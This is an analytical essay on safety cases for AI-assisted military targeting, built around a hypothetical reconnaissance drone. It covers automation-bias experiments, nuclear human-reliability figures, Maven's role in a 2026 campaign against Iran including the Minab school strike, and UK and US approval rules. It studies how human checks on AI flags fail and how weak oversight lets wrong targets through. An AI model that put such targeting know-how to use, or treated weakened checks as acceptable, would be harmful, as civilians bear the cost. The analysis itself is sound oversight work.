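The habit of refusing is the easiest of these to lose. A front-line operator sees 485 flags a day, ten of them wrong, so an operator who accepts every flag is right 98% of the time. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did.

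Airports address this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch. A force could similarly show operators recordings of civilian vehicles with false flags, provided the software kept these flags from reaching an artillery unit. The planted flags would keep operators alert and measure G5. Operators would have to catch at least 87 out of 100 to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 80% of wrong flags.

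### Four wrong flags or ten

If *N* civilian vehicles pass, the model wrongly flags a share *e* of them and operators catch a share *c* of the wrong flags, the number that get through is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

A model with a 2% error rate wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles. If operators catch 80% of these errors, they miss four, but if they rely on the model and catch only half, they miss ten.

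A more accurate model can make the drone less safe, because operators who notice that its flags have become more reliable may check them less carefully. Suppose the developers halve the error rate to 1%, which cuts the number of wrong flags from 20 to 10. If the share that operators catch then falls from 80% to 50%, five wrong flags get through instead of four. The improved model makes the drone safer only if operators still catch more than 60% of wrong flags.

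The formula can also understate the risk if *c* is measured on the wrong vehicles. A team might test operators on ordinary video without the model, find that they mistake 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and multiply that by the model's 2% error rate to get 0.1%, or one vehicle in 1,000. This treats the two kinds of error as independent, but the model mostly errs on vehicles that look military from above, which can mislead operators too. Suppose operators misjudge 50 of the 1,000 vehicles, including eight of the 20 that the model gets wrong. Both error rates are still as measured, but eight vehicles get through instead of one.

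Even this assumes that the operator judges each vehicle independently of the model. In use, the operator sees a box around a civilian lorry with the label "military" and starts looking for a gun. If the operator then mistakes the lorry for a military vehicle, the model's error has helped cause that mistake.

The team could remove the second effect by mixing flagged and unflagged vehicles and hiding the labels until the operator has decided. In the town, where the model raises about three flags an hour, adding one unflagged vehicle for each flag would take nine minutes of an operator's hour. At the front line, it would take about 146 minutes every hour, which requires four operators working up to 45 minutes each. Hiding the labels would not help when a horsebox looks like a launcher to everybody.

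### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other information should make a person doubt it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time.

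More worryingly, wrong AI advice can mislead specialists as well as students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. Experience helped a good deal, but a drone operator who did as well as the most experienced radiologists would still let through about 11 of every 20 wrong flags.

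*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study with a military theme. Horowitz and Kahn preregistered their predictions and recruited representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with the help of a decision aid, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI system, and as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description of the aid also affected the results.

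These results complicate military training, because a one-day introduction to AI might move operators from the group that distrusts it to the group that trusts it too much. This inference is tentative, because Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to levels of knowledge, and people who know more about AI differ in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

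The nearest good evidence on advice from language models comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. Every doctor had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to criticise its output. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All were free to ignore the advice and consult other sources. Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 85% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained errors.

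Targeting staff may have less chance to look elsewhere. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, expect operators to defer too much to language models because the recommendations are articulate and come with precise coordinates. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it is consistent with the doctors' results. Unlike a system that only draws a box around a lorry, a language model can give several plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

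People may still do better with AI overall, since correct advice helps them in other cases. But G5 concerns only the cases where the machine is wrong, and an average over all cases can mask poor results in those.

### How much credit nuclear analysts give to people

Nuclear engineers have used human-reliability analysis for decades to estimate how likely operators are to make errors, because some accident sequences end safely only if someone in the control room does the right thing. Analysts first check whether the action is feasible. If it takes ten minutes and only five are available, they assume it fails. Otherwise they take a basic error probability for that type of task, adjust it for conditions such as stress, and then consider whether one error makes the next more likely. Under a common design rule, engineers cannot count on any operator action in the first 30 minutes after a fault,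 so automatic systems have to cope alone until then.

The best-known source of figures on human error is a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. They assume that someone who routinely checks another person's work misses one error in ten with a written procedure and one in five without one. The second rate happens to be the same as that of the drone operators who catch 80% of errors.

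Swain and Guttmann also give formulas for what happens when a second person checks. If that person would miss a share *p* of errors alone, "high dependence" raises the share to (1 + *p*)/2 once the first person has missed one. For a supervisor who reviews the flags an operator has accepted, with *p* at 20%, the levels work out as follows:

| Dependence of the supervisor on the operator | Chance that the supervisor also misses the error | Wrong flags, out of 20, that get past both |
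|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.8 |
| Low | 24% | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 31% | 1.3 |
| High | 60% | 2.4 |
| Complete | 100% | 4.0 |

A supervisor belongs near the bottom of the table if they sit beside the operator, see the same screen and know that the operator has already agreed. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem. US guidance suggests that analysts should not normally claim that the chance of everyone in a sequence failing is below about one in 100,000, however many people there are, because something they share could cause them all to fail.

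A comparable rule for military AI might give an operator no credit when flags arrive faster than anyone can examine them, and otherwise credit for catching at most 90% of errors. A project could receive more credit only if trials with planted errors, run in the place of intended use, showed a higher catch rate. A second person with the same information would earn no extra credit. The credit would lapse when the context changed, since crews can carry trust in a machine from one setting into another, as US Patriot missile crews did in 2003.

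This rule would be severe for the drone. Applying the nuclear regulator's upper risk limit to the town allowed only one wrong flag in 2,900 to lead to a strike. An operator credited with catching 90% of wrong flags would reduce the risk by a factor of ten, so other measures would have to reduce it by a further factor of 290. The force would need a far better model or a separate source of intelligence, or it would have to forbid strikes based on flags over towns.

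The handbook's numbers warrant some caution because they rely heavily on expert judgement and describe reactor operators, who do not face deliberate deception as soldiers may. They are more useful for limiting the human reliability a project may claim without evidence than for predicting how a tired soldier will perform.

### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known test of people checking AI-assisted targeting. The main software was the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir and now used at every US combatant command, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

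CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a system that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. Vision models label possible targets with yellow boxes, and people are responsible for validating the labels. A user can select a possible target, compare the aircraft or missiles available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. Claude, Anthropic's language model, has supplied the system's language functions.

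Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he wrote that the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. He defined neither measure, and they probably describe different steps. The number of users had grown fourfold and daily consumption of AI data eightfold, so consumption per user had roughly doubled.

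Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. On the first day there were over 1,000, or one every 86 seconds. A single team checking those in turn would have had slightly less time for each target than the drone's operator has for one lorry. A hundred teams working round the clock could have spent 2.4 hours on each. Stanley didn't say how many people checked targets or for how long, so the pace alone doesn't show that the checks were hasty. Planners can also prepare targeting information for fixed sites, such as naval bases, years before a war.

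CSIS cites an assessment that, in exercises, about 20 people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement. The comparison supports the claim about speed, but not the claim about rigour and judgement, because it doesn't include error rates. The smaller cell also has about 99% fewer people who might notice an error.

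There is some evidence that human analysts had something to add. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports 2024 figures that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, and below 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The models have probably improved a good deal since then, but people are probably also more tempted to trust them.

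Stanley defends the system by arguing that humans and machines each make mistakes alone and can check each other, as he told a conference covered in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. The principle is sound to the extent that their mistakes differ. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The experiments support their concern, but neither the witnesses nor Stanley had a published catch rate from the campaign to settle the matter. Even the leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI in the strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

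### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. At least 95 others were injured.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until it was walled off sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had its own website.

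The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. A preliminary US military finding pointed to US responsibility in March (The New York Times, 2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the explanation that the missiles were meant for the base next door and hit the school by accident (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026), and it found that US forces had acted recklessly (Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). However, US forces may have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

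It is less certain why the building was on the target list, because the explanations come mostly from anonymous officials. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems weren't connected. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that for the sake of "expediency", commanders had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the target-development software displayed alerts. Both accounts could be true, since the first concerns one site and the second concerns old records in general. They call for different remedies, because connecting the databases would have delivered the note but wouldn't have made anyone act on an alert.

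AI's role in the strike is unknown. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Central Command declined to comment while the investigation continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, but there is no published finding on whether AI selected the school. Cole and Wilkinson's account, in which an algorithm reportedly identified the target, therefore remains unconfirmed.

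Descriptions of the language model's role also conflict. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by mid-July. Military leaders had held off for months on ordering the standard intelligence review that would help explain the error, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen).

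Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people with knowledge of the matter blamed human error. If they are right, the AI developers may be relieved, but the finding should concern anyone writing a safety case, because such a case relies on the humans. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. A person with full authority to reject the target may have reviewed the Minab file carefully and still approved it because the file was wrong. If Maven drew on the same file, the human and the machine would have made the same mistake for the same reason, and it would have been wrong to count them as two safeguards.

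Investigators may never establish what the software contributed. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. The drone's team can avoid this problem with little effort by having the system record, for every flag, the image, the model's version and score, the other information on the operator's screen, how long the operator looked, and who accepted or rejected it. Without such a log, the force could not tell after a bad strike whether G4 or G5 had failed.

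## The decision to field a system and who accepts the risk

Before a system enters service, someone has to decide that the errors operators will miss when checking its flags are acceptable. Engineers call this risk acceptance. In Britain, a commander makes this decision and is personally accountable for it. In the United States, acquisition officials make it, and larger risks require a more senior official.

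### Release to service in Britain

A British military aircraft enters service under a release to service, a document that permits the force to fly it within set limits. The project team that bought the aircraft recommends those limits. A release authority, who answers to the head of the service, not the project team, decides whether to issue the document. The drone's release could restrict flights to certain heights and light levels and forbid them over towns. It should also name the version of the recognition model, because a release for "image recognition software" would still cover a retrained model that nobody had tested.

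Duty holders work at three levels. A delivery duty holder, such as a station commander, manages day-to-day flying. The operating duty holder above them owns the Air System Safety Case and signs the safety statement. The senior duty holder is normally the head of the service. A duty holder who can't show that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable has to reduce it, refer it upwards or stop the flying.

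A duty holder who personally signs for the risk has good reason to question the evidence. But they also belong to the force that wants the drone, and refusing it may have worse consequences for them than approving it, because people will notice a grounded drone but may never trace a mistaken strike back to the person who signed.

The Defence Safety Authority supervises the duty holders. The Ministry of Defence set it up in 2015, combining the Military Aviation Authority, the regulators for other military activities and the investigators of serious accidents. The Defence Safety Authority can order a unit to improve or stop an activity. It does not accept risk on a duty holder's behalf, since it would then be regulating its own decisions.

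The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, including the Defence Safety Authority. Each officer submits a yearly statement, with evidence, on whether their organisation has the right processes for using AI responsibly. They do not certify systems, and they are not responsible for system-level assurance or deployment. If the drone's model led to a strike on a family car, the duty holder would have to explain why the drone was flying, and the senior officer would have to explain whether staff had a way to raise doubts about the model.

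No one is clearly responsible for accepting the risk of strikes based on wrong flags from the drone's model. Duty holders are responsible for flight safety, while a separate operational chain of command decides what to attack. An aviation duty holder could reasonably conclude that an artillery strike was outside their responsibility, and the artillery commander could reasonably assume that someone had already approved the model. The drone's release should therefore name the person who accepts this risk, and that person should have authority over both the operators and the use of their reports.

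### What changes in war

These duties still apply in war, but what counts as reasonable changes. A precaution that is practicable in training may get a patrol killed in combat. For such cases, British aviation rules provide special clearances, including one for operational emergencies, that allow use on less evidence or at a higher risk than a normal release would. The Secretary of State can also exempt the armed forces from parts of safety law in the interests of national security.

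The courts add a protection called combat immunity, under which soldiers owe each other no duty of care in negligence while fighting. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim from a soldier whose hearing was damaged when his sergeant fired a howitzer during the Gulf War. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), some claims concerned soldiers killed by bombs in Iraq while riding in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers. Others concerned a British tank that fired on another British tank, and the claimants argued that the ministry should have supplied identification equipment and better recognition training beforehand. By four votes to three, the Supreme Court refused to dismiss the negligence claims before trial, holding that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly.

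A court would probably not second-guess a drone operator who accepted a wrong flag under fire, but whoever decided months earlier to send operators to war without training them on horseboxes would have much less protection. Most of a safety case records decisions made before the fighting, and those are the decisions a court is most likely to examine. The doctrine concerns civil liability, so it does not excuse anyone from the law of armed conflict.

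### Severity, probability and rank in the United States

The Pentagon issued its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, in 2012 and amended it in 2023. Under the standard, project teams estimate how bad an accident would be and how likely it is, then read the risk level from a matrix. The probabilities below are the standard's examples, which teams may adapt.

| Chance over the system's life | Catastrophic (death) | Critical (permanent partial disability) | Marginal (lost working days) | Negligible |
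|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme manager may accept a medium or low risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, must decide whether to accept a serious risk, and the service's most senior acquisition official must decide whether to accept a high risk. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the programme executive officers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's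 push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The new executives presumably take over the decisions on serious risks.

The team can classify the risk from hazard H1, in which the model flags a civilian vehicle, for the town behind the lines. The model raises about 20 wrong flags a day there. If operators catch 80% of them, four get through. Commanders usually have other information, so suppose only one in 100 of the accepted wrong flags leads to a strike. That makes one mistaken strike every 25 days, or ten over a drone's life of 250 flying days. The severity is catastrophic and the probability is frequent, so the risk is high. To bring it down to serious, the team would have to make such strikes about 10,000 times rarer.

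The team could also lower the risk rating, without making anyone safer, by counting mistaken strikes per vehicle seen. Four in every 100,000 looks like a "remote" probability, and a catastrophic accident with a remote probability is only a serious risk, which someone less senior could accept. A reviewer should therefore check the unit of exposure before arguing about the number.

#### Software control categories

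For software, as in civil aviation, the standard sets how carefully developers must work instead of asking for a failure rate. The amount of work depends on the severity of the accident and on how much control the software has. For accidents that could kill, the scheme looks like this:

| Category | What the software does | Version of the drone's model | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance of safe intervention | In a munition that picks its own target | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
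| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows a warning that needs immediate action | In a munition whose operator can abort the dive | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | On the reconnaissance drone, if operators and a separate source both check flags | The same without code analysis |
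| 4. Influential | Informs operators, who need not act on it to prevent an accident | On a drone that only suggests where to point the camera | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no role in safety | In a program that counts traffic for planners | None specific to safety |

The reconnaissance drone belongs in category 3 only if its safeguards are independent. An operator who watches the same hazy video as the model is a poor independent safeguard, so the team would need something else, such as a patrol's report, before claiming category 3.

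If a team leaves the required work unfinished, the standard assigns a default risk level, which is "serious" for category 3 software whose failure could kill. A team that bought a general-purpose model and could not analyse its design would have to report this risk, even if the model had done well in every test. This default is sensible because someone must then openly accept the risk of not having that knowledge.

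### Two senior reviews for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons need further approval under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in 2023. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe two reviews. Before formal development begins, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military uses it in operations, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

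Under the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgement, a commander could judge the area suitable and launch a weapon that then selects targets by itself, without anyone approving each shot. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and break off the attack or request operator input if it can't. These conditions resemble operating limits, so the reviewers need much of the evidence that a safety case would contain.

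The reconnaissance drone would not need either review, because it carries no weapon and an operator decides on each flag. If engineers loaded the same model into a loitering munition that selected its own targets, both reviews would normally apply. The directive therefore bases review more on how autonomous the weapon is than on how much a human decision depends on software.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, describes the weapon and states how long the waiver is expected to last. It does not require a new notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues suggest adding one, because otherwise an urgent waiver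 could continue for years without renewed attention.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Congress was working on its own version for the 2027 act. As of July, the House draft required procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. The Senate draft set out a much more detailed policy but did not deal directly with waivers.

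### A proposal for an American assurance case

The United States does not generally require a safety case for a military system. A project instead collects separate approvals for safety, cybersecurity, performance and legal compliance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that these separate reviews miss risks specific to AI. In its example, a security team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, although neither checks whether an enemy could make it move dangerously by placing a misleading pattern in front of its camera.

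Kapusta and colleagues work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They propose a single assurance case. Its top claim is that the system, used within a defined scope, will work as intended and create no unacceptable risk at any point in its life.

A project would begin by describing the system and its foreseeable misuse, breaking the top claim into smaller ones, and agreeing on who would review the evidence. It would then test, improve and test again until the stakeholders accepted the case. After fielding, it would monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appeared. Acceptance would last only while the system stayed within its scope and remained effective, and its risks remained acceptable.

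The proposal could save time as well as improve safety. At present, the drone's developers might have to repeat a test or rewrite its results for several offices. With a shared case, one trial of whether operators reject wrong flags could support the claims about safety, performance and legal compliance.

The framework's top claim also combines mission success with risk, which British practice keeps separate, so a commander could present more detected launchers as compensation for more wrongly flagged lorries. A safety case for the drone would have to defend claim G2, that wrong flags very rarely lead to a strike, however much the model helped the mission. The framework also leaves each project to set its own acceptable level of risk, methods and roles. Kapusta and colleagues recognise that practical use needs more detail and plan to provide templates and examples. They do not apply the process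 to a real system, so their claim that it would speed up fielding remains a prediction.

### The American push for speed in 2026

The Pentagon has since moved towards fewer approvals. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered an "AI-first" force and told his staff to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

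The board can't waive operational tests of major weapons, because Congress requires them by law. But it might be able to waive the two senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 and the rules on which ranks may accept each level of risk, because these rest on department policy. The strategy does not list which requirements the board may waive. If a board whose purpose is removing barriers can waive a hold point, a project team may find it easier to apply for a waiver than to finish the test.

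The strategy also directs the CDAO to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. For the drone, this would matter if the force had replaced its specialised model with a bought general-purpose one. A team with a secret set of several thousand images could test a new model's error rate in a day or two, but operator trials take longer. Thirty days of traffic like the town's would produce about 600 wrong flags. Even if operators caught every one, by the rule of three this would show only that fewer than one in 200 gets through. The nuclear regulator's upper risk limit allowed one in 2,900. The deadline therefore favours evidence about models, although evidence about people is usually scarcer.

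Hegseth also ordered that AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" wording and that models be free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A safety case should not depend on a supplier's terms of use anyway, but removing these restrictions leaves the force with more to do, because lawful use is much broader than safe use. Flying the drone over the town might be lawful even if no one had tested it in those conditions.

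The June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has more balanced wording. It makes assurance one of four aims, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability, and calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its definition of robustness includes performance outside intended operating conditions, which most test programmes cannot demonstrate. It also bars companies from materially changing a model that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help the drone's team, because a supplier could no longer replace the version the team had tested without telling anyone.

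The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026), dropped the earlier document's layers of review before deployment. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the new memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and providing no money for that work. The first criticism is only partly fair, because the memorandum gives defence and intelligence leaders, working through the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. But it does not say who must be satisfied with the results before a system goes into use. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month target for new models to this memorandum, but the target comes from the January strategy.

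They support much of the Pentagon's removal of barriers and call it long overdue, but they criticize it for not building the capacity to evaluate what it was letting through. In May the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. It also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

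#### Slower deadlines from Congress

Congress has asked for a more structured process, but on a longer schedule. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. If suppliers release new models every few months and the Pentagon adopts each within 30 days, it will have replaced many models before the first assessments are due.

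The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excludes systems still in research or testing. A drone with 200 operators would fall below that threshold even if many people lived under its flight path. The number of users is easy to count, but it measures how widely the department uses a system rather than how many people the system could harm. Basumallik and colleagues similarly warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

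Another provision, section 1513, directs the Pentagon to weigh the harm from slower AI development against the benefit of better security when it sets rules for contractors. Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI and report by 31 January 2027. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget and has to meet only once every three months.

#### What GAO found in October

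The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme was meant to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust in it. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the programme was working. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Its 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 tasks. In April, 29 of them were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

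GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Six respondents had identified risks in operational use. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions. Some of the projects were also at an early stage.

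The results show that the Pentagon already had gaps in its oversight when Hegseth decided to speed up. They can't show that his strategy weakened oversight, because the survey ran from June to August 2025, months before he signed it. Ten projects are also too few to represent all 378.

The staffing figures are more worrying because they concern the people who would fill those gaps. The office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials in four parts of the department had problems during that period that the council could have helped with. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed, but by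 22 October it had done neither. An earlier GAO recommendation, that the department set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, was also still open in September 2025.

### When waiting costs lives

The argument for fielding systems quickly is stronger than the word "blockers" suggests. A safety case for a new system usually counts the deaths the system might cause, but nobody records the deaths that result from fighting without it. British soldiers, for example, died in the Snatch Land Rover, which was already in service and needed no new approval. The Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that the Ministry of Defence had been slow to respond to roadside bombs, and that the delay in providing better protected vehicles should not have been tolerated.

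In November 2025, Defense News reported that Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." An enemy that updates its drones every month can make a carefully approved system useless before it arrives. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth also wants the department to treat barriers to testing and contracting as operational risks.

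A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the drone would save *b* lives a day and a hold point delays it by *T* days, so the delay costs *bT* lives. Suppose also that the hold has a chance *q* of revealing a fault that would kill *k* people a day, and that without the hold the force would take *L* days to notice the fault. The hold saves lives on balance if

*qkL* > *bT*.

If the drone saves one soldier every 20 days, a 30-day hold means an average of 1.5 more soldiers die. If the hold has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would cause one strike every ten days and kill two people each time, it saves more lives than it loses, on average, only if the force would otherwise take more than 75 days to notice the fault. The formula gives equal weight to the lives of soldiers and foreign civilians, which a commander may not do, and every input is uncertain.

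The chance *q* depends on what happens during the hold. It may be substantial if testers spend the month showing operators wrong flags, but it is zero if the file is only waiting for a signature, and then the delay has no benefit. Reformers are right to attack that kind of delay, but the January strategy puts testing on the same list as paperwork, even though testing is what makes *q* greater than zero.

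The delay *L* before anyone notices a fault is often longer than a commander would expect. People notice a drone crash the same day, but a strike on the wrong lorry behind enemy lines may look like a success on video, and no one may check on the ground. The school in Minab had been separate from the naval base for about ten years when the missiles hit it. Fast fielding is therefore easiest to defend for systems whose failures are obvious, such as navigation aids, and hardest for those that choose or suggest targets.

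Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and stop using it. By this argument, if a force skipped the trials to field a drone sooner, its operators would end up ignoring the drone's flags.

### Widening use as evidence grows

A project team can first field a system for a narrow purpose, collect evidence, and then ask for permission to widen its use. Flight testers have worked this way for decades, expanding the range of speeds and altitudes at which a new aircraft may fly.

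The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, applied the method to AI pilots. In 2020, a Heron Systems program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Engineers then put AI pilots into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could take control at any time. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents. By September 2023, the AI was manoeuvring against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones, and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Officials said the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

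The programme made 21 test flights in under a year and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, which is good evidence that careful staging need not be slow. It is weaker evidence that the AI was safe, because even 21 flights without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 13% per flight, and the developers kept changing the software, so each version flew only a few times. The method worked because the aircraft had a trustworthy safeguard in its safety pilot, who could feel a dangerous manoeuvre and stop it. The drone's operator may never find out that a flag was wrong.

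Plans for autonomous ships also proceed in stages. The International Maritime Organization distinguishes ships with automated help for the crew, remotely controlled ships with a crew aboard, remotely controlled ships without one, and fully autonomous ships. In 2017, the Norwegian company Yara planned to take its container ship *Yara Birkeland* through such stages, from sailing with a crew in 2018 to full autonomy from 2020. The ship entered commercial service in 2022, still with a crew. The delay is reasonable, since the ship could carry cargo while its makers gathered evidence. But removing the crew also removes the people who would put out a fire, so years of safe steering with a crew aboard can't fully justify sailing without one.

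For the drone, the stages might be as follows:

| Permitted use | What the force must show before allowing it |
|---|---|
| The drone records flags, but crews and patrols do not see them | The drone is safe to fly, and the model has passed tests on stored images |
| Operators use flags to warn patrols | Analysts' checks of the recordings agree with the tested error rates |
| Operators may request strikes at the front line, with a second source for each target | Operators catch enough planted wrong flags at front-line workloads |
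| Operators may request strikes over the town | New trials in town traffic meet a stricter limit |

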